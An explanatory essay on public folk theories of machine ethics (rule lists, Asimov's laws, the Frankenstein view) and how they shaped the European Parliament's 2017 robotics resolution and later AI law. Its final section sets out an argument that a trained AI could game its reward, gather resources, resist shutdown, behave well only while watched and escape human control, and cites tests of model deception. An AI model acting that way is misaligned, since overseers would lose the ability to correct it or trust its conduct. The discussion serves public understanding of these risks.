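# Public folk theories of machine ethics and their influence on AI legislation

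## What folk theories of machine ethics are and how they are studied

A folk theory is an everyday, untaught explanation of how something works and why it goes wrong. People hold such theories about illness, money and computers, and, now that artificial intelligence (AI) is in daily use, about machines that talk, advise and decide. Folk theories of machine ethics are about what would make a machine behave well or do harm. They matter for law because legislatures are writing rules for AI, and few of the voters who ask for those rules or the legislators who draft them have studied how the systems work.

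The classic example of a folk theory concerns thermostats. Kempton (1986) interviewed Americans about how they set theirs and found two theories in use. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off. In the valve theory, it works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. The valve theory contradicts engineering knowledge, but Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held it, and it may serve them well from day to day. In the book version, *Two theories of home heat control* (1987), Kempton calls such a theory "folk" because a social group shares it and people learn it from everyday experience or from one another. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar cases, enables predictions and guides behaviour. By that standard, "AI is scary" is not a theory unless it comes with an explanation,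 such as "because anything that clever will want to be free".

Cognitive scientists study much the same thing as "intuitive theories", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as informal, usually incomplete and almost always causal. These theories resist correction, even in experts. Professional astronomers, for example, take longer to verify a statement about orbits when it conflicts with the intuition that the earth is at the centre. One person can also hold two contradictory theories. Many people believe both that a species has a fixed essence and that species evolve. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker, and that researchers and policymakers also hold informal accounts alongside technical ones.

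### What a theory adds to an opinion

A folk theory explains why the policy a person supports in an opinion poll makes sense to them. Suppose three people tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI. One thinks programmers have left out some important rules and wants a compulsory code of conduct. Another expects clever machines to slip out of control and wants a ban on building them. The third is thinking of fraudsters who fake voices and wants longer prison sentences. The poll counts all three as supporters of regulation, but a legislator would need a different bill to satisfy each of them.

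In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) identified eight folk models among home computer users, four of viruses and four of hackers. People used these models to choose software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked home computers, thrive because many owners have models that leave out this threat and so take no precautions against it. In *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, Kempton found that people also understood a new problem, global warming, by fitting it into categories they already had, such as air pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. Someone who thought warming was a kind of ozone loss had good reason to believe that the solution involved spray cans.

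With AI, four theories deserve attention:

- On the rule-list view, a machine behaves well if its makers give it the right list of rules. If it does harm, they left a rule out or worded one badly.
- On the Frankenstein view, a made mind will escape or turn on its makers. The mistake lies in making it at all, whatever the makers intended.
- On the bad-actors view, AI is a neutral tool and harm comes from people who misuse it. The machine needs no ethics of its own, only decent owners.
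- On the never-a-person view, a made thing cannot have a mind, rights or responsibility of its own. When a machine does damage, some human or company has to answer for it.

The bad-actors and never-a-person views are easily compatible. The Frankenstein view fits poorly with both, but one person can still hold all four views and use whichever suits the case.

### How AI systems get their behaviour

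How well these theories fit the facts depends on where a machine's conduct comes from, and nobody programs the conduct of current systems line by line. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT begin with pretraining. The model predicts which word or piece of a word comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further towards the conduct they want, using curated examples of instructions with good responses and a reward signal based on people's judgments of its answers. This is a large part of what researchers call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Lin stresses that the further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not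 a separate filter that someone could remove to leave a neutral model. Companies do also add written instructions and separate filters to the finished model, and these come closest to what most people mean by rules. But much of what the system tends to do comes from training, and its developers have to test it to find out how it behaves.

### How researchers get at the theories

Much of a folk theory is tacit, so asking people to state theirs reveals little. The slowest way to study these theories is the long cognitive interview. For *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank, interviewed 25 Americans for about two hours each to learn "how people think, rather than what they think". They let participants direct the conversation, then searched the transcripts for assumptions that people relied on without stating them.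 An interview of that length can reveal that someone uses two conflicting theories and which one influences their thinking more. The researchers judged 25 interviews enough because new ones no longer revealed new patterns. That is a reasonable test of which theories exist, but it does not show how common they are. The results also depend heavily on the coders, who may find patterns because they expect them.

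Closed survey questions can measure how common a belief is. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey in which 70% of respondents said that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, makes mistakes at least sometimes. Majorities also thought that it at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes things up and fails to follow instructions. These are beliefs about how the technology behaves, so they are much closer to a theory than approval or disapproval is.

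Closed lists are a problem in surveys because they offer people answers they would never have thought of. Wash and Rader, in *Too Much Knowledge?*, put causal beliefs about computer security to a large representative sample of US internet users and found that many held their beliefs about viruses and hackers only weakly. Whitmarsh (2009) describes a US survey in which most respondents, when shown a list, accepted a range of problems as possible effects of climate change, including oxygen shortages and war. When people were asked without a list, they mostly mentioned the weather. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling literature, cite a 2022 poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about an invented politician. They also found that 89% of the questions in a large database of AI surveys gave respondents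 no way to answer "I don't know". Someone who agrees with a survey statement about AI may therefore hold a settled theory or be guessing on the spot. Researchers can reduce the problem by interviewing people first and basing the survey statements on what they said.

Asking people for metaphors is a compromise between the interview and the list, because a metaphor takes only one sentence and thousands of people can answer in their own words. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors of how Facebook's News Feed and Twitter work. With another 1,547 people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers which tend to go together, to reduce the metaphors to a few underlying theories. They repeated the analysis on a third sample. Metaphors can be ambiguous, however. Someone who compares AI to a dog may mean that it learns from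 rewards or that it might hurt someone.

In media content analysis, researchers count the topics, tones and frames in news or social media without surveying the public. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some causes and solutions and leaves out others. In a review of this research, Dreksler and colleagues report that studies generally find news coverage of AI more optimistic than pessimistic, contrary to talk of a "Terminator Syndrome" in the press. But coverage doesn't show what readers believe, and Dreksler and colleagues could not find a study that directly tracked coverage of AI against changes in public perception.

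Researchers use survey experiments to test cause and effect, showing randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and comparing their answers. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding that people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city favoured rehabilitation over punishment more than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. This kind of result would matter most for AI law because it links how people picture a problem to the remedy they choose. However, the effect comes from a short text, usually read minutes before the question and with nobody arguing the other side, and a lifetime of films, headlines and arguments may work quite differently.

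### A year of metaphors for AI

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues recruited 12,933 Americans through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to give metaphors for AI. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months, with no data for the other four because of technical problems. Each month's sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants were asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and completed a sentence of the form "AI is like … because …", then answered questions about trust. Filtering, which included removing 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, left 11,790 metaphors.

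To code them, the researchers had a language model turn each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped the ones that lay close together. The program placed about 80% of the answers in 50 clusters. The team then merged clusters by discussion until they agreed on 20 "dominant metaphors", and assigned leftover answers to the nearest group if the resemblance was strong enough. About nine answers in ten ended up in a group. These are the largest groups, with some smaller ones of interest:

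| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | no clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | falling |
| Assistant | 8% | rising |
| Robot | 8% | rising |
| Computer | 7% | falling |
| Child | 4% | rising |
| Genie | 4% | no clear trend |
| Teacher | 3% | rising |
| Friend | 2% | rising |
| Lifeform | 2% | no clear trend |
| God | 1% | rising |
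| Thief | 0.5% | no clear trend |

No single picture comes close to a majority, and no monster is on the list. The closest are the robots, which include the Terminator, and the lifeforms, a group for things that grow and might outgrow human control. The absence of monsters should not count for much against the Frankenstein view, because the question was about how AI works, not what might go wrong with it.

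The team also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound. A language model estimated how likely a human pronoun was in place of "AI", compared with "it":

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A metaphor counted as human-like if it scored above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a far more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". To measure warmth, the team tested whether a metaphor's meaning was closer to words such as "friendly" or to their opposites. They measured competence the same way, using words about ability.

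Over the twelve months, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, both relative to their starting levels, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors such as "friend", "teacher" and "assistant" were replacing "computer" and "search engine". This is weak evidence that the never-a-person view is losing ground, because the human-likeness score is based on which pronoun suits the sentence. Someone who calls AI an assistant may mean only that it takes over chores, and may not think of it as a person at all.

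The metaphors modestly predicted trust. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust between participants. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. Frequent use was the strongest predictor, followed closely by warmth and competence. Participants who described AI as a "thief" tended to trust it less, while those who described it as a "brain" or "god" tended to trust it more. Cheng and colleagues make no causal claim. Seeing AI as a friend may lead people to trust it, but they may also come to see it that way because it has been useful to them. The study did not ask whether participants wanted laws on AI, which is a different question from whether they trust it.

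### What people take "AI" to mean

Respondents often have different things in mind when they read the word "AI", although all of the above assumes that they are thinking of roughly the same thing. Dreksler and colleagues note that surveys have used the word for driverless cars, chatbots, facial recognition and the whole field, sometimes substituting "algorithms" or "robots", and that most questions ask about AI in general. In a 2018 US survey that they discuss, people gave similar answers about which applications use the technology whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both. This makes polls easier to compare but harder to interpret, since it suggests that people don't clearly distinguish between the terms.

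*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), the best-known study of how the public understands AI, reported on a survey of 1,078 people in the UK, 85% of whom had heard of AI. Asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 people answered. Of these, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed. Nearly 8% volunteered some anxiety, and 36 of these answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

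Cave and colleagues worried that people pictured AI as robots, because someone who imagines a metal body will think of armed machines sooner than of a biased program that sorts job applications, and will presumably want different laws. Some respondents had drastic expectations even after the survey gave a sensible definition of AI and described eight possible futures. At that stage, 44% had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely.

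Those figures are now dated. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, two weeks into the fieldwork for another British survey, the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which warned that its results described attitudes before the surge of interest. Hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot since then, so one might expect fewer people to picture AI as a robot. The evidence from the American metaphors is mixed. Only 8% of participants chose a robot, but that share was rising, and the participants were answering a different question in a different country. The May 2025 survey avoided much of the ambiguity about what "AI" means by asking about generative AI by name. That probably gives clearer answers, but it leaves out the other things people have in mind when they tell a pollster that AI frightens them.

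### From a theory to a law

If folk theories influence legislation, they must do so in several steps. A story or an experience gives people a theory of what makes machines dangerous. The theory makes a certain demand on government seem obvious. Legislators hear the demand and base a bill on its problem definition, or account of what is wrong. That definition then points to a remedy, such as a ban, a licence, a disclosure duty, a criminal penalty or liability for damage.

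Any of these links can fail. People may already hold the theory and pick the stories that suit it. They may hold it firmly but demand nothing, because AI matters less to them than rent or hospitals. Legislators may take their definition of the problem from companies, civil servants or their own folk theories, without any public involvement. They may also choose a remedy before defining the problem, because a suitable agency already exists or another state has a statute to copy.

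A bill's fit with a folk theory is weak evidence that the theory influenced it. For example, a law against malicious deepfakes fits the bad-actors view, but its sponsor could have written it based only on police reports. A stronger case would need signs that the theory existed before the bill, that it reached the drafters, and that they would have written a different bill without it.

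## The view that a machine is safe if it has the right rules

According to the rule-list view, a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice because somebody forgot to forbid it, and the fix is to add a rule. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are a famous literary version of this view, and the European Parliament cited them in a 2017 resolution. The drafts, amendments and speeches survive, so one can trace fairly closely how the folk theory influenced the legal text.

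### The case for rules

Anyone can read a written rule before the machine goes into service, object to it, and check afterwards whether the machine followed it. Democracies govern people this way. They set speed limits and fine drivers who exceed them, rather than examining every driver's character. It would be strange to hold machines to a vaguer standard, since most people expect them to be more predictable than drivers.

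Rules have also worked well for most of the machines people know. A lift doesn't move while its doors are open, and a microwave oven turns off when someone opens it. Engineers decide on these safeguards in advance, and inspectors test them without having to consider the machine's values. People who expect rules to make chatbots safe too are generalising from good evidence, but chatbots are very different from lifts and microwaves.

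The best argument for rules may be that they give outsiders more power over how a machine behaves. A company that trains "good judgment" into its system has decided whose judgment counts as good, and outsiders will struggle to find out what it decided. A list of prohibitions is easier to contest, because a parliamentary committee can strike out one line and add another. A voter who distrusts technology companies could reasonably prefer rules for this reason, even if the resulting machine behaved somewhat worse.

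### What Americans think is inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI works. The institute's own analysis was about attitudes, but it released the full dataset, and the education researcher Punya Mishra, in *How do people think AI works* (2026), used it to work out what people believed about the technology:

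| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is AI doing when it replies? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing the next words from learned patterns (correct) | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
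| | Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

Two-thirds of respondents (the 45% and the 21%) chose an answer in which the chatbot's reply exists before anyone asks the question. If that were true, someone would have put each bad reply into the chatbot and someone could remove it, so the demand for better rules would make sense.

None of these questions was about ethics, however. Rules for writing don't govern behavior, so someone could believe that programmers wrote the grammar and still expect the machine to turn on them one day. Inferring the rule-list view from this survey seems reasonable as a matter of common sense, but respondents weren't asked to make that connection.

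The figures also need some discounting, because respondents picked from a list and 42% of them had never used a chatbot. Blind guessing among four answers would put 25% on each, so the 28% who were right about how AI replies may include very few people who knew. The 45% for the database is too high to be guesswork alone, but the 33% for programmers' rules is closer to what guessing would produce. Experience doesn't seem to correct the database theory, since Mishra found that 44% of regular users held it and only 27% chose the correct answer. On the question about learning, older people tended to choose programmers' rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to be right. The belief in programmers' rules may therefore fade as generations change, although a single survey can't distinguish a generational difference from people changing their minds as they age.

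### Asimov's laws and how they fail

Asimov, an American science fiction writer, set out three laws for robots in the story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

People often offer Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as the answer to dangerous machines, probably because the list is short, ranked and apparently complete. But his stories are about the laws failing, and the plot of "Runaround" depends on a conflict between two of them.

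Two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, and they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some. They give the order casually, so the Second Law pulls on Speedy only weakly. Speedy is also an expensive model, and the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law to protect the investment. There is something near the selenium pool that can destroy a robot. As Speedy walks towards the pool the danger grows, and so does the push to retreat, while the pull of the order stays the same. At a certain distance the two balance:

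pull of the order (constant) = push of self-protection (stronger nearer the pool)

Beyond that distance, Speedy obeys the order and advances, but any closer and the robot backs off to protect itself. It circles the pool for hours while the men run out of time. One of them finally breaks the deadlock by walking out into the heat and risking his life, which triggers the First Law.

Under the laws as written, Speedy should have walked in and accepted the damage, because the Second Law (obedience) outranks the Third (self-preservation). Nothing was wrong with the laws themselves, but the makers had built the ranking as a set of strengths, so a weak order did not override Speedy's unusually strong instinct for survival.

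Other stories show gaps in the laws' wording. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm, and its lies do more damage than the truth would have. Decades later Asimov added a "zeroth" law that puts the safety of humanity above that of any single person. This leaves a robot to work out what is good for humanity, a question too large to entrust to a one-sentence rule. Asimov also had a professional reason to write about the laws failing, because his plots depended on it.

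### The European Parliament's robotics resolution

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament, was Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg. Her draft appeared in May 2016. Because only the European Commission can propose EU laws, the final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked it to propose legislation on who pays when a robot does damage.

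The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules on robotics begins with fiction. Its first recital (a clause that gives reasons for the text) traces the dream of intelligent machines from Frankenstein's monster and Pygmalion's statue to the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. A later recital applies Asimov's laws of robotics to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because "those laws cannot be converted into machine code". This is an odd use of the laws. A designer can take care not to injure people, but it is hard to see what a manufacturer should do about the duty to obey orders, and the recital doesn't explain.

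The European Parliament's requests were more practical. It wanted a register of advanced robots, a possible EU agency for robotics, and a study of compulsory insurance like that for cars, with a fund for victims whom no insurance covers. It also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records the logic behind their decisions. People were to remain responsible "at least at the present stage", and a trainer's share of the responsibility was to increase with the length of the robot's training. This link between training and responsibility is surprising in a text that cites Asimov, because it is close to how AI systems now get their behaviour.

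The proposal that made the headlines was one of six options for the Commission to study. It was to create, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, and companies have it as well as people. A robot with this status would presumably need its own money or insurance to compensate a victim.

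An annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers. Under the code, researchers should ensure that robots act in people's best interests and do not harm them. This resembles Asimov's laws, except that the responsible agents are humans. The annex also contains a model licence for designers, with instructions to build in kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable and let people know that they are dealing with a robot. One passage keeps the rule-list view almost intact, since it has robots taking decisions according to a "pre-set hierarchy of values", though it also allows adjustments case by case.

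### What members wanted to change

Members' amendments show which parts of the fiction they cared about. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) and the 131 amendments after it, in the committee papers of October 2016, include two proposals to delete the Frankenstein recital. One came from the Greek member Eleftherios Synadinos and the other from three liberals, including Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia. A Bulgarian member, Angel Dzhambazki, wanted to keep the recital and add that people had "feared" intelligent machines as well as fantasised about them. None of these proposals made it into the final text.

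The dispute over a different recital mattered more. Delvaux's draft expressed the Frankenstein view, warning that within a few decades AI could surpass human intelligence in a way that threatened humanity's power to control "its own creation" and even the survival of the species. The liberals moved to delete this warning. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, moved to keep only the statement that AI might overtake human intellect, and Delvaux herself offered to replace "a few decades" with a long-term perspective. The adopted recital says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The adopted text still mentions Frankenstein's monster in its opening line but omits the warning about losing control.

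The recital on Asimov's laws also changed. The draft applied the laws to engineers "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware", which suggested that the laws would then apply to the robots themselves. Synadinos proposed deleting the whole recital. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, both of the centre-right group, proposed removing the clause about self-awareness and applying Asimov's laws to the processes that give robots autonomy and self-learning. The final version omits self-awareness and extends the recital to robots with built-in autonomy.

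The committee had expert advice against all of this. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study the committee had commissioned, called it wrong to mention either robot consciousness or Asimov's laws, and urged members to resist "calls to establish a legal personality based on science fiction". Members removed the mention of consciousness, though not necessarily because of this advice, and kept Asimov's laws. They also corrected the title of Asimov's story, which the draft's footnote gave as "Runabout", but the final text has the wrong year.

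### The debate and the vote

The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The full Parliament debated it on 15 February 2017, and several of the speeches were about the fiction. The Hungarian edition of the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), prints most speeches in their original languages.

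Kallas said that books and films start emotional discussions but make a poor basis for decisions, and that anyone who thinks of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* will "get it wrong". Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, was honoured to see Czech literature in the report but thought it wrong to mix science fiction with a real problem such as liability. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared the report to a cheap pulp novel and complained that Delvaux had copied its rules of conduct for robots out of science fiction. He thought legal personality for robots was much worse and called it a bioethical "no-go". Another member asked whether he had read the report. Gericke had quoted the clause on legal personality as if it required the new status, but the adopted text only lists it for study.

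Most objections to electronic persons were unrelated to novels. Gilles Lebreton of the French far right argued that the status would let manufacturers and users escape responsibility, which would please powerful lobbies. Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian Democrat, argued much the same. The Czech member Jiří Pospíšil objected that European law, following Roman law, had recognised only natural and legal persons for two thousand years. The Italian socialist Sergio Cofferati challenged the basic premise of the rule-list view. He said that ethics concerns people, so the person who creates a machine should carry the ethical responsibility, and that placing it on the machine would be misleading.

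Delvaux opened by assuring the chamber that robots are not human. She reported hearing worry from her fellow citizens when she discussed jobs. No speaker in the European Parliament's record cited voters' belief in machine rules as a reason to adopt them.

The resolution passed the next day, but the Parliament's own publications give different counts. Its press release that afternoon (European Parliament, 2017) reported 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) gives the same figures in what looks like the same release, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123. The summary in the Parliament's legislative database, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Most people cite the press figures. The majority was large on either count, and electronic persons stayed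 in the text despite attempts to remove them.

### From electronic persons to the AI Act

The Legal Affairs Committee also ran an online public consultation, but it opened only about a week before the vote and continued into the spring, too late to shape the resolution. About 300 people and organisations answered, and most wanted EU regulation. Because respondents chose to take part, their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

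In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics, Nevejans among them, published an open letter to the Commission opposing "electronic person" status for robots. They argued that a robot with the legal status of a human would have a claim to dignity and other human rights. A robot with the legal status of a company would need humans to represent and direct it, so the new status would add nothing. They also blamed the idea on people overestimating what robots could do, which they traced partly to science fiction and sensational news.

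The Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, when it adopted another resolution on AI liability, with Voss as rapporteur, that rejected legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary. Some US states have since gone further and passed laws that deny AI systems legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The original request survives mostly in the EU's revised product liability law, which treats software as a product and which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026.

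The AI Act of 2024, the major law that followed, sorts AI mainly by the risk of its uses. It does not create electronic persons or set commandments for machines. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. From December 2027, after a postponement, companies that supply or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. All these rules apply to companies, which may build their machines however they like as long as the result complies.

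### What the fiction changed

Asimov's laws were 75 years old when the Parliament voted. They certainly reached the drafters, because Delvaux put them in the draft, but it is much harder to show that members would have asked for anything different without them. The 68 numbered paragraphs that contain the Parliament's requests make no reference to fiction. Insurance and the victims' fund come from motoring, and the debate over electronic persons kept returning to company law. If the Parliament had deleted both literary recitals, as several members wanted, the Commission would have received the same requests.

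Even the engineers' code seems to owe more to engineers than to Asimov. In 2010, experts convened by two British research councils wrote five principles of robotics, intended as a realistic replacement for Asimov's laws. The principles are addressed to the people who design, build and use robots. Under them, humans, not robots, are responsible agents; robots are products that must be safe and secure; designers must not deceive vulnerable users about a robot's nature; and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. They also rule out robots designed mainly to kill, except for national security. The European Parliament's annex has "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", and its licence for designers calls for robots "designed using processes which ensure their safety and security". The British wording is almost identical, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

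South Korea had a similar experience a few years earlier. In 2007 its industry ministry began work on a robot ethics charter with a small team that included a science fiction writer. The draft required robots to obey humans and not hurt them, and it also had articles for manufacturers and users. The country's 2008 law on intelligent robots, which Nevejans cites for its definition of a smart robot, defined the charter as a code of conduct only for the people who develop, make and use robots, and no longer for the robots themselves.

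In Korea, Britain and the EU, people who set out to write rules for robots, or at least started from a famous set of them, ended up writing rules for humans. They did so because they needed somebody who could read the rules, pay a fine and turn up in court, not because they had all stopped believing in rules.

The fiction did give opponents an easy target. Gericke could wave a pulp novel at the chamber because the report mentioned Asimov in a footnote. In the Robohub opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), a supporter complains that most coverage of the committee's vote led with "personhood" and passed over the code of conduct, which the writer considers the most important recommendation. If the report had not opened with Frankenstein, electronic persons might have looked less like a fantasy and more like a dull proposal about insurance. But the legal objections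 were strong enough to defeat the idea by themselves.

### Rules in systems that learn

The most obvious objection to the rule-list view is that a trained system does not execute rules. Training can make a language model likely to refuse a request for help with a bomb, but it cannot guarantee a refusal. The European Parliament overlooked this in its 2017 resolution when it insisted that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. That demand is fair if each decision follows from a rule, but developers of large language models still cannot meet it in general.

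The second difficulty is that rules leave gaps, because the people who write them cannot foresee every case. This would be true even if a machine could follow rules perfectly. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Robotics engineers ran into this problem as soon as robots left the factory. As Nevejans explains, they could not program in every situation a robot would meet, so they turned to machines that sense their surroundings and adapt. Learning systems exist partly for this reason.

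Rules can also conflict. Suppose a chatbot's rules require it to answer medical questions accurately and never to give information that could help someone hurt themselves. A user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The user might be a worried parent who needs the answer at once, or a suicidal person who should not get it in the same form. If the rules are ranked, as Asimov's were, the chatbot will resolve the conflict the same way every time, which will be wrong for one of these users. The makers could add a rule for telling them apart, but that rule would need exceptions too.

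A list of rules does not give a machine the understanding that people bring to the law, which weakens the analogy between governing machines and governing people. Speed limits, for example, govern drivers who already know that they may exceed them to get out of an ambulance's way, and judges deal with the cases that the legislature forgot. Law can be brief because it relies on this understanding.

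Companies that build AI systems write lists of rules, or something like them. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, comes closest to Asimov's laws of robotics. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication.

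OpenAI has been moving in the other direction. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave, and in October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept some firm boundaries and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that it made the change because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which is Hart's point about the park. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also combines a few absolute prohibitions with long explanations of why the company wants Claude to act in certain ways.

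Believers in rules can fairly cite these documents as support, since three competing companies would hardly bother with written principles if they were useless. But the documents don't work the way believers suppose. Developers use them largely to train models and to judge the results, so what matters is how much of the text the model's behaviour reflects.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether the right rules make a machine safe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways to train older Claude models out of misbehaviour. One was to train a model directly on cases like those in the test, which is roughly what someone with the rule-list view would do. The model's score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. Another was to train the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas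 then fell to about zero, even though it had not been the one facing the dilemma in training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

These are one company's experiments on its own older models, and behaving well in a fictional dilemma is easier than behaving well at work. Still, they count against the simple form of the rule-list view, because patching the known failures did not make the models better in general. They give more support to writing principles down, as long as the text includes the reasons. They do little to settle the argument about power. A law that made companies publish their principles would let voters see what a company had decided and object to it, but somebody would still have to test the model to find out whether it had learned the principles.

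## The view that the creation will turn on its makers

The Frankenstein view is named after Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818). People who invoke the novel may be making any of three claims, which have little in common and warrant different laws.

One claim is that humans should not have the power to create a mind, and that disaster is the punishment for taking it. Shelley's subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, suggests this reading, since Prometheus stole fire from the gods and suffered for it. If the claim is true, careful engineering won't help, because creating a mind is itself wrong.

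Shelley's own plot is closer to a story of neglect. Victor Frankenstein runs away in horror as soon as the creature comes to life. It learns to speak and read, and approaches a family hoping for friendship, but they drive it away. Only then does it begin to kill people Frankenstein loves, and it tells him that misery made it cruel. A reader could fairly conclude that Frankenstein should have looked after it. Applied to AI, this would be an argument for treating machines well, which none of the bills discussed below proposes.

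The last claim is that a capable system may pursue aims its makers did not intend. It does not assume that the makers sinned or that the machine has a grievance. Of the three claims, only this one is close to what alignment researchers argue.

Politicians tend to mix the idea of overreach with the alignment argument. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate, to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists among the bill's findings Elon Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon", which is a picture of overreach. Representative Brad Sherman of California is nearer to the alignment argument. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes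 a bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than a tool in human hands. But Sherman also wants to prevent self-awareness, which is a separate matter, since a system could pursue a harmful aim without being aware of anything and a self-aware system might be harmless.

### How a system could end up with the wrong aims

The strongest case for the third claim goes roughly like this:

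1. Developers can't write aims directly into a large AI system. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them.
2. Different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose a company trains an AI to run its customer service and rewards it when complaints fall. The AI might learn to solve customers' problems, or it might learn to make complaining difficult. If the company only counts complaints, it can't tell which.
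3. The difference may not show until the system has options that it lacked in training, such as permission to redesign the complaints form.
4. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, access and time, and very hard to achieve after somebody switches the system off. A system that plans ahead therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.
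5. If it understands its situation, it also has a reason to behave well while people are checking, because they would retrain it if they saw what it would otherwise do.
6. If it is much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, they may be unable to take back control.

The first three steps are well supported, since developers do find their models taking actions that nobody intended. The last step is a forecast. The two steps in between have some support from tests. Sherman's office cites research published in *Nature* on models capable of deception, cheating and plotting murder in pursuit of a single goal. Misconduct in a test is weaker evidence than misconduct in actual use, but it shows that the behaviour is possible.

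A sceptic can accept most of this and still expect things to turn out fine. Engineers usually discover faults while they are small, and a company that notices its customer service AI hiding the complaints form will fix it. The argument ends in catastrophe only if systems become uncorrectable before anyone notices. Believers reply that step 5 makes this more likely as systems improve, because more capable systems would be better at hiding.

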